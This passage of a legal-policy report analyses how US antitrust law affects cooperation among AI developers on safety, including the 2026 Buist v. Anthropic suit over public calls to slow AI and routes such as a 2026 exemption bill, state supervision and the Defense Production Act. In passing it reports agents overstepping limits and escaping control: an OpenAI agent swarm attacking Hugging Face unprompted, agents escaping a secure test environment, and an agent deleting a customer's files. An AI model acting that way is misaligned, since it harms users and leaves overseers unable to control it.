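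Developers have other reasons not to share safety information. Reporting an accident can embarrass a company, and sharing a good safety method may improve a competitor's product. The Frontier Model Forum lists competitive disadvantage, regulatory penalties and legal liability among the fears that discourage sharing. Schnabel and Crane concede that personal rivalries may matter too. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and later sued it, and Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Musk's company SpaceXAI has not joined the Forum, although it is subject to the same antitrust law as the six companies that have.

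The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. If he is right, companies are passing up lawful cooperation, either because their lawyers are too cautious or because the companies themselves don't much want to cooperate.

Fear of helping competitors and fear of legal costs can deter a developer at the same time. Suppose sharing a safety test would save a developer $5 million in expected accident costs, but would cost it $4 million in sales by helping competitors and $2 million in expected legal costs. The developer would keep the test to itself because the costs exceed the savings by $1 million. It would share the test if either cost disappeared, so neither cost alone explains its decision.

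A pause is different because it would cost developers much more. If stopping alone for six months would cost a developer $5 billion in sales, a few million dollars in legal costs would hardly affect its decision. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That condition is about competitors' behavior, but the most obvious way to meet it is a contract with inspections, which would be very risky under antitrust law. The law could therefore block a pause that the companies wanted, even if commercial interest explains why none of them pauses alone.

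### Interested witnesses and better evidence

Almost everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. The developers would benefit from legal protection, and they support the Forum that employs Meserole. He asked for guidance that the Forum's members want, though the Forum has a policy against lobbying and he said he was not advocating particular policies. Schnabel and Crane drafted a legislative proposal in 2025, and their institute advised the sponsors of a bill now before Congress. On the other side, Ferguson would lose some enforcement power under an exemption. Having a stake doesn't make any of them wrong, but there is no independent count of safety projects that antitrust advice has stopped.

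AI developers could help answer this question by listing the joint safety projects their staff proposed over the past two years, which ones they abandoned, and why. The case that fear of antitrust law has deterred cooperation would be strong if lawyers rejected most of the abandoned projects on antitrust grounds, but weak if executives rejected them to protect a competitive lead. Companies normally keep legal advice confidential, but they could publish a summary or show the list to a congressional committee in private.

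Another test is what companies do when antitrust law is not an obstacle. A developer can generally publish an incident report without agreeing on anything with a competitor. A developer that publishes many such reports but avoids private talks with competitors can plausibly blame antitrust law, but one that keeps its incidents secret from everyone is more likely protecting its reputation or its products.

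Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department views a proposed collaboration. Just Security objects that the review often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent threat. But distillation is a continuing problem, and a developer that asked in 2024, when Anthropic was requesting general guidance, would probably have had an answer well before Meserole testified. A letter wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, so a company might reasonably decide that one wasn't worth requesting. Still, a detailed request would be better evidence that a company sincerely wants to cooperate than another general call for clarity.

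If Congress passes the bill, researchers could compare cooperation before and after. Incidents and government pressure might increase all safety work, so researchers should look especially at the kinds of sharing the bill newly protects. If companies begin exchanging much more of that information while their other safety work changes little, antitrust law was probably a serious obstacle. If companies still don't share it, researchers will need another explanation for the lack of sharing.

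## Did the developers' public calls for a slowdown in 2026 amount to an illegal agreement?

The public evidence suggests that the calls probably did not amount to an illegal agreement. In September 2026 the heads of four AI companies backed a call to slow AI development, and four of their customers sued, alleging an illegal pact. The executives' statements show a shared opinion, but much less clearly a commitment, and the customers will struggle to prove that they lost money. However, three of the companies had also been talking in private, and records of those talks could change the answer.

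### From the June essay to the September replies

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would expect to pause if its rivals did, in an essay from its institute about AI that could design its own successors. As Felstead recounts, Anthropic had in mind several well-funded developers in several countries all stopping under the same conditions.

The employees' open letter followed on July 28. It mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and its signers included high-ranking people at several leading developers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The signers addressed their request to the government, not to one another.

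Amodei went further on the morning of September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors and, since about the summer, had been improving drastically faster. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

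Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei admitted that parts of the second step were "legally challenging", and he asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

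Elon Musk replied within about an hour, writing "Dario is right" (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI's Altman agreed developers needed to control the pace of frontier development and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and connected it with an industry standards body he had proposed in July.

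Two days later Altman added that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. Lehane, his policy chief, confirmed the private talks on September 15.

### What the subscribers allege

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on September 18 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* places the plaintiffs in Florida and California. They want to represent all paid subscribers to these services in the United States.

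The suit has a single count, under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly have restricted output and quality. If they prove such an agreement, there is a good chance the court will apply the per se rule. They are asking for a jury trial, triple damages and an injunction.

The plaintiffs say the defendants did nearly everything in the open, whereas plaintiffs in cartel cases usually allege secret meetings. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, the other executives' replies as the acceptance, and Lehane's remark as the confirmation. As Stan points out, they have no leaked emails or inside witnesses, and they do not accuse the companies of inventing their worries about safety. The one private element they allege is a working group of company representatives that has met regularly since July. They argue that the waiver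 request shows the companies knew the risk, and that Altman's decision to go ahead without a waiver shows intent.

The plaintiffs oppose a private agreement among the four AI companies that takes the place of regulation or an antitrust exemption. They accept that any of the four may slow down on its own. They also don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that such agreements would make AI more dangerous because they would leave safety to companies that exist to make a profit.

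OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the other three defendants' responses on October 15. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins has scheduled the first case conference for December 23. No outlet appears to have reported what the defendants filed, or any ruling on the claim, so this section discusses the defenses available to them under earlier cases.

### A shared opinion or an agreement?

The executives agreed in the everyday sense that they held the same opinion, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) used the word in that sense. An agreement under Section 1 also requires that the companies committed themselves to a common plan, and publicly stating the same opinion does not by itself amount to such a commitment.

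The Supreme Court set the test for complaints like this one in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*. Customers had sued the regional telephone companies, which stayed out of each other's territories even after Congress opened those territories to competition. The plaintiffs cited a newspaper interview as evidence of an agreement. In it, the head of one company said that moving into a neighbor's territory might make quick money but would not be right. The Court threw the case out because parallel behavior and a suggestive remark did not make an agreement plausible when each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory.

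The Court added in a footnote that the trial judge could read the full articles the plaintiffs had quoted. This should help the AI companies. The plaintiffs quote Amodei's claim that coordination would let developers slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which sounds like a cartel. But he goes on to mention the American lead in AI in the same sentence, and he was explaining how developers could get time for safety research. Altman's remark about not waiting also looks milder in full. Just after welcoming federal safety requirements, he said OpenAI did not need an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". That work could easily mean inspections and tests. Altman's statement that progress should be slower is harder to explain away, but it is still an opinion about what ought to happen.

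The defendants also have an innocent explanation for the timing. They had all seen the same attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei had just published a long essay that reporters would ask them about. The only step Altman is known to have accepted that day was the one on evaluators, which a company can take alone. None of the quoted statements gives a speed, a date or a limit on computing power. A cartel needs terms like these so that its members can tell whether anyone is cheating.

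The plaintiffs have two good answers. First, the evaluators could check compliance with a slowdown. Amodei called them "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments", so OpenAI arguably accepted the means of policing a slowdown before anyone had settled its terms. Second, courts treat conduct that would hurt a company acting alone as a sign of an agreement, because the company presumably expects its rivals to join in. Anthropic and the signers of the July letter have explained why slowing down alone would hurt a developer badly. The more convincing their explanation is, the more suspicious it would look if several of them slowed down at once.

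An older dispute over airline baggage fees resembles this one. In October 2008 the head of AirTran told investors that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but had held off because Delta, its main competitor in Atlanta, did not charge. Delta announced a $15 fee within weeks, and AirTran followed. Passengers sued both airlines, and in 2010 a judge allowed the suit to proceed. After both sides had spent years gathering evidence, he ruled for the airlines in 2017, and an appeals court agreed.

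AirTran's remark resembles Anthropic's June statement that it would expect to pause if others did. The passengers had a stronger case than the AI subscribers because both airlines had imposed the fee, but the passengers lost. The airlines still spent years in court over a few sentences that one of them had said in public, and a general counsel at an AI company will probably remember that more than the final ruling.

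### The private talks

The talks that Lehane described are more promising for the plaintiffs than anything on social media. They make the complaint stronger than a list of similar opinions, and a judge might let the case go forward because of them. If so, the companies would have to hand over emails and meeting notes.

The case would then depend on what the companies discussed. Competitors may meet, and the Court in *Twombly* gave little weight to the telephone companies' membership in the same trade associations. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discussed how to test models or report accidents, they faced little legal risk. If the notes show that they compared training schedules, or that one company offered to hold back a model if another would too, the plaintiffs would have the agreement they need, and the public statements would look like part of it.

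Musk's SpaceXAI has the best chance of early dismissal. Lehane did not name it as a party to the talks, and most of the public evidence against it is a three-word post. A plaintiff has to connect each defendant to the agreement, so SpaceXAI could win dismissal even if the other three do not.

An offer can also cause legal trouble even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the FTC settled a case under section 5 of the FTC Act with Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, because its chief executive had proposed a truce in a price war during a call with investors. The *Buist* plaintiffs can't use this theory because subscribers can't sue under that act, but the FTC could apply it to an AI company that publicly invited its rivals to delay their models.

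European authorities have also acted against public announcements. In 2016 the European Commission accepted promises from 14 container shipping lines to change how they announced planned price increases, because it feared the announcements were helping them coordinate. Since a "concerted practice" needs no formal deal, the exchange of September 12 is probably somewhat riskier in Europe than in the United States. Constantin adds that Amodei has nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver.

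### The right to ask for a waiver

Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, American companies may join with their competitors to ask the government for almost anything, including a law that would hurt other competitors. In the first case, from 1961, railroads paid for a publicity campaign against the trucking industry and helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to the campaign, even if the railroads only wanted to damage the truckers. In the second, from 1965, the Court extended the protection to lobbying of executive officials.

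The July letter and Amodei's request for a waiver are well within this protection. So are the companies' approaches to Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed those approaches as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The plaintiffs mostly concede that all of this is protected, since they say the companies are free to ask.

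The protection for lobbying doesn't cover what companies do while they wait for the government to act. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees, and the city soon gave in. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the boycott was illegal, although the lawyers were free to lobby together for higher fees. In the same way, AI companies may jointly ask Congress for a limit on the pace of AI development, but they can't agree to follow one themselves to show Congress that it works. The doctrine therefore protects the request to the government in Amodei's essay but not the proposal to competitors.

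It is less clear whether the plaintiffs may use the waiver request as evidence. The Court said in the 1965 case that a judge can admit evidence of lobbying if it helps to explain the purpose of other conduct. A jury may therefore hear about the request, but it doesn't prove much. Someone who applies for a permit to close a street knows that closing it without one is illegal, but probably hasn't closed it yet. Amodei's request suggests that he thought the most sensitive conversations had yet to take place. Lehane's account weakens that reading a little, since some conversations had already begun.

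The plaintiffs don't need to prove guilty knowledge. The Supreme Court required proof of intent for criminal antitrust charges in *Gypsum*, but a civil plaintiff can win by showing that an agreement harmed competition. The waiver request would mainly affect how jurors feel about the defendants. If courts gave it much more weight, they would punish the companies for taking a route that the plaintiffs themselves accept.

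### What the subscribers have lost

An agreement can violate section 1 before anyone carries it out, so the Justice Department would not have to wait for a developer to delay a model before suing. Private plaintiffs have a harder task, because they can collect damages only for losses they have already suffered.

The plaintiffs say they suffered a "quality-adjusted overcharge": their subscriptions cost the same as before, but part of what they pay for is a steady supply of better models, and a slower supply is worth less. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and an agreement delays by three months a better model that would have been worth $4 a month more to her. If 25 million subscribers each lost that $12, the total loss would be $300 million, which would be tripled to an award of $900 million.

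The theory is sound in principle, because a company can cheat its customers by letting a product get worse as well as by raising the price. But damages would be hard to prove, because the plaintiffs would have to show when each model would have appeared without the agreement and what it would have cost. If the company would have charged $24 for the better model, the subscriber in the example has lost nothing. Some customers might also prefer to wait for a model that makes fewer mistakes, such as deleting their files. And a subscriber who uses a chatbot to write birthday messages may not care about the delay, which makes it harder to treat millions of subscribers as one class.

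The plaintiffs admit that they sued early. Companies take months to develop a model, so an agreement made in September could not have affected many products by the time of the suit. But the plaintiffs argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release models.

There has been little sign of a general slowdown since then. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that everything was now happening faster. OpenAI said in late September that it was pausing training for a second time, according to Fortune, but its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment, which is enough to explain the pause without an agreement between rivals.

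ChatGPT subscribers have already sued Microsoft, claiming that it undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused Microsoft's request to send the dispute to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That case is only roughly comparable to *Buist*, because it concerned a company and its supplier, while *Buist* concerns an alleged pact among rivals.

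The request for an injunction is stronger than the claim for damages, because a court can grant an injunction against a loss that is only threatened. The plaintiffs still need to show that an agreement exists and is likely to hurt them. Even if they succeed, the court could do little more than forbid the companies to coordinate their pace. It would be very unlikely to order Anthropic to train a model faster, and any company could still slow down on its own. But if the order were broadly worded, the companies' lawyers might also cancel talks about accidents and testing.

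### The White House Accord and Anthropic's delay

All four defendants signed the September accord on outside evaluators, formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord does not appear to give them the government's approval to coordinate, because each company would handle its evaluators separately. Amodei presents it as support for the first step of his plan. The second step, in which companies would set limits on progress together, is the one that needs legal protection.

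Even explicit encouragement from the White House would not protect the developers from this lawsuit. In a 1940 Supreme Court case, oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and approved. The Court ruled that officials could not grant immunity unless Congress had given them the power to do so. An AI company could point to the Accord to explain why it hired an evaluator, but not to excuse an agreement with Google about release dates. The plaintiffs could argue that the Accord gives all four companies similar monitoring, but that argument is weak as long as the companies have agreed on nothing for the evaluators to monitor except safety.

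Anthropic's announcement of November 30 matters more because it involves an actual delay. Amodei said the company had postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no specific incident had prompted the decision, and smaller research projects would continue. He described the delay and several other measures as voluntary and unilateral, and repeated that he considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

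If the description is accurate, the delay is legal, and the plaintiffs have already conceded that Anthropic may do this. The delay also weakens one of their best arguments, because they need the judge to believe that a company would slow down only if it had a deal with its rivals, and Anthropic has apparently done so without one. But a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than a long pause, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would make a large one alone.

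The plaintiffs can respond that the announcement came 11 weeks after the alleged pact, and that a defendant in an antitrust suit would call its decision unilateral whether or not it was. The delay also lets them point to a specific product that will probably arrive later, which they could not do when they sued. They would still have to show that Anthropic expected something from its competitors in return.

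The competitors' next moves could therefore matter a great deal. If OpenAI and Google don't slow down, Anthropic's November delay will look like one company's choice. If they announce similar delays in January, each could still say that it was following Anthropic's example, which the law allows. But the plaintiffs could then point to several rivals slowing down at once after weeks of private talks, and a judge would be much more likely to let them read the emails.

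## How could safety cooperation be made lawful?

AI developers can already get some legal protection for sharing incident reports and testing each other's models. A joint slowdown is much harder to protect, because a court may treat it as an output restriction and the federal agencies can't stop a customer from suing. Protecting one would probably require an act of Congress, a state program or a president willing to use defense powers. The table lists the routes, roughly from weakest to strongest.

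| Route | Whom it binds | Time needed | Could it cover a slowdown? | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Nobody outside the agencies | Months or years | Only as a statement of the agencies' views | Private, state and European cases |
| Review letter or advisory opinion | Mainly the agency that issues it | Often months | Unlikely | Private, state and European cases |
| Registration of a joint venture | American courts | Days | No | All suits, but without triple damages |
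| The 2026 bill | American courts, if it passes | None after notice | Yes, for six listed risks | Conduct outside the exemption; European cases |
| State supervision | Federal antitrust enforcers and courts | A new law, then a review of each plan | Yes | Other states' laws; European cases |
| Defense Production Act agreement | American courts | Several months | Possibly | Conduct outside the agreement; European cases |
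| Binding safety rule | Every developer it covers | Probably years | Yes | Anything companies agree on beyond the rule |

### Guidance from the agencies

The Justice Department and the FTC issue guidance to companies on how they expect to treat types of conduct. From 2000 to 2024, their main guidance for competitors who wanted to work together was the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which contained two "safety zones". The agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20 percent of the market, or a research collaboration if at least three other independent groups could do similar research. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se.

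Adams, Baker and Clark, the three imaginary developers with 80 percent of the market, would have been far outside the first zone. To qualify for the second, they would have needed three capable outsiders, and there are few at the frontier. The guidelines therefore gave the largest AI developers less protection than people who complain about losing them suggest, although they did explain how the agencies would analyze a collaboration outside the zones.

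The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The FTC voted three to two to withdraw them, and Ferguson, now its chairman, voted against. Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, objects that the agencies did this in the last weeks of the Biden administration with no plan for a replacement. On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into what new guidance should cover.

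Several of the groups that replied asked for guidance on AI safety or security. Just Security lists RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, and Schnabel and Crane's own Law Reform Institute among them. Abbott, writing for the Mercatus Center, wanted the agencies to presume that genuine joint research on AI helps competition. Felstead wants new guidelines to describe when a pause could fall under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule.

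The agencies had issued nothing on AI security by early August and seem to have issued no new guidance since. Companies have had to rely on remarks like those in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, from April 2026. Omeed Assefi, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned companies against "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" and said his staff discussed it every day, which a cautious lawyer would probably read as a reason to wait.

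The agencies' short joint statement of April 2014 on sharing information about cyberattacks is a good template. In it, they explained that such information is usually technical, like the signature of a piece of malicious software, and very different from prices or business plans. They could issue an equally short statement on sharing information about jailbreaks, signs of distillation and reports of dangerous behavior, and use it to warn companies not to share release dates or costs. They wouldn't have to settle every other question about collaboration first.

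Guidance would help much less with a slowdown. Even if the agencies announced that they would apply the rule of reason to a pause after a failed safety test, a judge hearing a subscriber's lawsuit could still apply the per se rule. A new administration could also withdraw the guidance, as the last administration withdrew the 2000 guidelines.

### Letters about a particular plan

A company requests a business review letter by describing its plan to the Justice Department and supplying the documents. The department replies by saying whether it currently intends to sue. The procedure covers only conduct that has not started. The department can change its mind later, though it would be awkward to prosecute a company that had disclosed everything and kept to its plan.

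FTC advisory opinions work much the same way. The commission can issue one if the question is new or important, and its staff can answer simpler requests. If the commission withdraws an opinion, it won't sue over what a company did in good faith while relying on it, as long as the company disclosed the relevant facts and stops promptly.

Advisory opinions often take months too, according to Just Security, but the agencies can speed up both procedures. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. Under this faster process, the Justice Department cleared a plan that July by Eli Lilly and five competitors to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments.

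AI developers could also reduce the effect of the delay by requesting review of a standing procedure. If Adams, Baker and Clark wanted to exchange details of accounts that seem to be distilling their models, they could submit one protocol listing what they will share, who may see it and what they will leave out. A five-month review would delay them only once, and afterwards an engineer could send a warning the same day. The Justice Department normally publishes its letters, so smaller developers could copy the protocol.

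A letter approving a joint slowdown is much less likely. The department would have to state in writing that it did not object to leading competitors agreeing to hold back their products. Even with such a letter, the *Buist* plaintiffs, or others like them, could still sue.

### Registering a joint venture

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives companies protection that binds courts. Congress passed it in 1984 as a law on joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge joint ventures covered by the act under the rule of reason. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss, not three times that amount. This also applies to suits under state antitrust law.

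If Adams, Baker and Clark set up a joint laboratory to develop safety tests, and a court later found that the laboratory had cost customers $40 million, the three would owe $40 million rather than $120 million. They would still have to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers.

The act suits a laboratory like this one but is a poor fit for other kinds of safety cooperation. Schnabel and Crane point out that AI researchers often need to collaborate before anyone has written a contract, so they will generally have nothing to register. The act's definition of a joint venture also excludes most agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture. Adams, Baker and Clark could register a joint study of dangerous training methods, but not a promise to stop their own training runs during the study.

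Since 2004 the act has also protected organizations that develop standards, if their procedures are open and balanced. It protects only the organizations, so companies on their committees are still liable if they use a safety standard to shut out a competitor, as the steel companies did with plastic pipe.

### What the Chamber's experts preferred

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether AI developers that agree to slow down need special protection. According to the Chamber's *The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. The Chamber published their answers without names or a count, so the size of the majority is unclear.

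Several of the experts distrusted Congress more than they distrusted the AI companies. One expected a single exemption for every case to be incoherent and preferred a business review letter, but wished for more confidence in today's agencies. Another noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. A third thought the developers had already shown that they could not be relied on to protect the public, and wanted regulation in advance. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

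The panel's preference makes sense for incident reports and joint tests, which are probably legal already, but less sense for the slowdown the Chamber asked about. One expert argued that the Supreme Court's decision in the engineers' case may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against competition at all. The expert preferred guidance to an exemption, partly because guidance is easier to correct. But if the expert is right about the case, guidance can't make a slowdown legal, because an agency, unlike Congress, can't overrule the Supreme Court's reading of the Sherman Act.

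### The 2026 bill

On July 23, 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, together with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. It would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could share information and assistance, including software, hardware, data and staff, and they could agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI. Both exemptions apply only to six risks:

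- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organization they control, steals, distills, builds or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or its operators lose control of it, with serious effects on security or on public health or safety.
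- AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer, its users or the government to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
- AI improves AI autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
- Somebody gains unauthorized access to AI, if this creates a substantial risk of those harms or benefits one of the four countries.

The list covers most of what Amodei described in September, including AI that helps build its successors and swarms of agents that escape control. It leaves out much ordinary safety work. Baker's report about an agent that deleted a customer's files would probably not qualify, and neither would joint work on fraud or on chatbots that harm teenagers. Companies that wanted to cooperate on those problems would still depend on the rule of reason.

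The bill lets companies share information without telling the government anything. A company that receives the information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. The protection for information sharing does not cover price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolizing, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information, so it might not cover an agreement to close the same suspicious accounts.

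Before delaying models together, the companies must write to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They can then act without waiting for a reply. If one of Clark's models escaped from its test environment and began to rewrite the code that trains it, the three companies could send their notice on Monday morning and stop similar training runs that afternoon, sooner than any other route would allow.

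They would have to justify it afterwards, because the exemption is an affirmative defense, which the companies must prove applies. They must show that they probably acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. If Adams's finance chief had written in an email that the halt would also save $400 million in computing costs, the plaintiffs would show it to the jury. The saving might be only a side effect, but the companies could spend a year or two in court proving that.

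Today, a detailed contract to pause, with inspections and penalties, gives plaintiffs proof of an illegal agreement. Under the bill, the same contract could also be the companies' best evidence, because terms tied closely to one danger would help prove that their purpose was to address it.

The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the pause on the ground that the companies can't prove their defense, or that the pause, however well meant, is reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. The second ground could matter a lot for a long slowdown. If American developers are only four to six months ahead of foreign ones, as Meserole testified, the Attorney General could argue that a six-month halt would give China the lead. A halt of a few weeks would be much easier to defend.

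The bill would keep the notices secret. It exempts them from freedom of information requests and lets the Justice Department use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction and to pursue one. Secrecy is reasonable because a notice might describe a dangerous flaw that nobody has fixed. But customers might never learn that their suppliers had agreed to hold a product back. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay and doesn't require an outside expert to confirm the danger.

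### The 2015 law and Latta's amendment

Schiff and Banks adapted their bill from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies still worried about private and state lawsuits after the agencies' 2014 statement, so Congress passed the act 20 months later. It lets private companies share information about cyber threats, and help each other against them, without violating federal antitrust law or state laws consistent with it. Schnabel and Crane think the act made the law far clearer, though it may not have changed much about what was legal.

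The 2026 bill goes further than the 2015 law. It protects joint delays, which the earlier law did not, and it drops customer lists and information about future competitive planning from the things companies may not exchange. The sponsors probably had to drop them, since companies can't trace distillation without discussing accounts or coordinate a delay without discussing releases. But future plans are also what members of a cartel most want to know. Even if the 2015 law worked well for cybersecurity, therefore, that wouldn't show that the new bill is safe.

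A statute can also expire. Congress let the 2015 law lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. The new bill has no expiry date, although it borrows several definitions from the old law.

On June 18, a month before the bill, Latta offered a different version, the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to a larger House bill. It covers nearly the same risks and puts the same burden of proof on the companies, but protects them less. It exempts exchanging information and assistance for "coordinating strategies" to delay AI, while the July bill also exempts the agreement to delay. Under the amendment, companies could be fairly sure that they were allowed to discuss a pause but less sure that they were allowed to carry one out.

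The amendment also requires notice to the FTC as well as the Justice Department. Its exemption ends if either agency "determines" that the companies are acting in bad faith or are unreasonably anticompetitive. The literal wording would let an official expose the companies to private suits without first persuading a judge. Because the president now has so much control over both agencies, a developer that had quarreled with the White House might not want to rely on the exemption. The July bill is better on this point because it requires the government to make its case in court.

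Neither version appears to have become law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators tried to use the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, and had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in it earlier in the year. The companies have since made an exemption politically harder to pass by asking for the broader one, which the administration dismissed, according to Law360. Apart from the worry that an exemption would protect the largest developers, the July bill's main weakness is that companies would learn whether they were protected only after being sued.

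### Supervision by a state

*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law, so companies might not need Congress to act. A good precedent is *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California program that restricted the sale of raisins to keep prices up. In the 1940 season, this output restriction let growers freely sell only 30 percent of their standard crop. More than 90 percent of California's raisins went to customers outside the state. The Court still held that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain a state acting as a government.

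Later decisions extended this state-action immunity to private companies that follow a state's policy, if two conditions are met. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, explains that the state must have clearly articulated a policy that permits the anticompetitive conduct and must actively supervise what the companies do. The companies must prove both, according to a case quoted in *General Exemptions and Immunities*.

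California could meet the first part fairly easily by passing a law declaring that frontier developers may agree to delay dangerous models. Such plans usually fail the second part. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down California's system for wine prices, although the policy was clear, because producers set the prices and the state enforced them without reviewing them. In 1992 it held that a state does not supervise companies simply by having the power to object. California officials would therefore have to study the evidence for each pause and be able to change or end it, and the companies would have no immunity if the officials said nothing.

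California can't solve this by appointing the developers' own experts. North Carolina left the regulation of dentistry to a board of mostly practicing dentists, which tried to drive cheaper teeth-whitening providers out of the market. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Requires "Active State Supervision" over State Regulatory Agency* recounts how the board claimed immunity as an arm of the state. The Supreme Court rejected that claim in 2015 because the providers' competitors controlled the board and no one else in the state government supervised it. An AI board run by engineers on loan from Adams, Baker and Clark would have the same problem, and a state may struggle to hire anyone else who understands frontier models.

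State-action immunity is still contested. California's recent AB 1340 lets ride-hailing drivers bargain together over pay and declares that the immunity applies. Mondaq's *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity?* argues that such a declaration can't turn private collusion into an act of the state. The Court said in *Parker* that a state can't make a violation lawful just by authorizing it, which supports this argument. A state AI law would need a working regulator behind it, even if the legislature had stated its wishes clearly.

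If the program met both conditions, it would protect a slowdown from federal antitrust action by the Justice Department, the FTC and private plaintiffs. But it would not displace the antitrust laws of other states, such as Texas or New York, where customers would also be waiting for the delayed models. Congress could also override the program. Any state could create one under federal antitrust doctrine, but California is the natural candidate because several of the leading developers have their headquarters there.

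### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the federal government bring competitors together and protect their agreements from antitrust liability. The president, or an official acting for him, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. A federal official then chairs the meetings and keeps a full transcript. Before an agreement takes effect, the Attorney General must consult the FTC chairman and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve its purpose.

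Companies that follow the agreement have a defense against civil and criminal cases under federal and state antitrust law, unless they acted in order to violate those laws. The oil companies in the 1940 case had no such defense.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency, to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment and drugs. Although five months is quick for a government, it would be a long delay in an AI incident. But an agreement can last five years, so officials could prepare one in advance and adopt detailed plans under it later.

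Whether such an agreement could cover a slowdown is less certain. Officials have generally used section 708 to increase the supply of goods such as ships or masks. Nothing in its wording clearly rules out an agreement to hold back a dangerous product, but a challenger would argue that an act about production was never meant for that. Politics is a bigger obstacle, because the White House would have to sponsor the agreement, and so far it has preferred an accord under which each company deals with its own evaluators.

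### Binding safety rules

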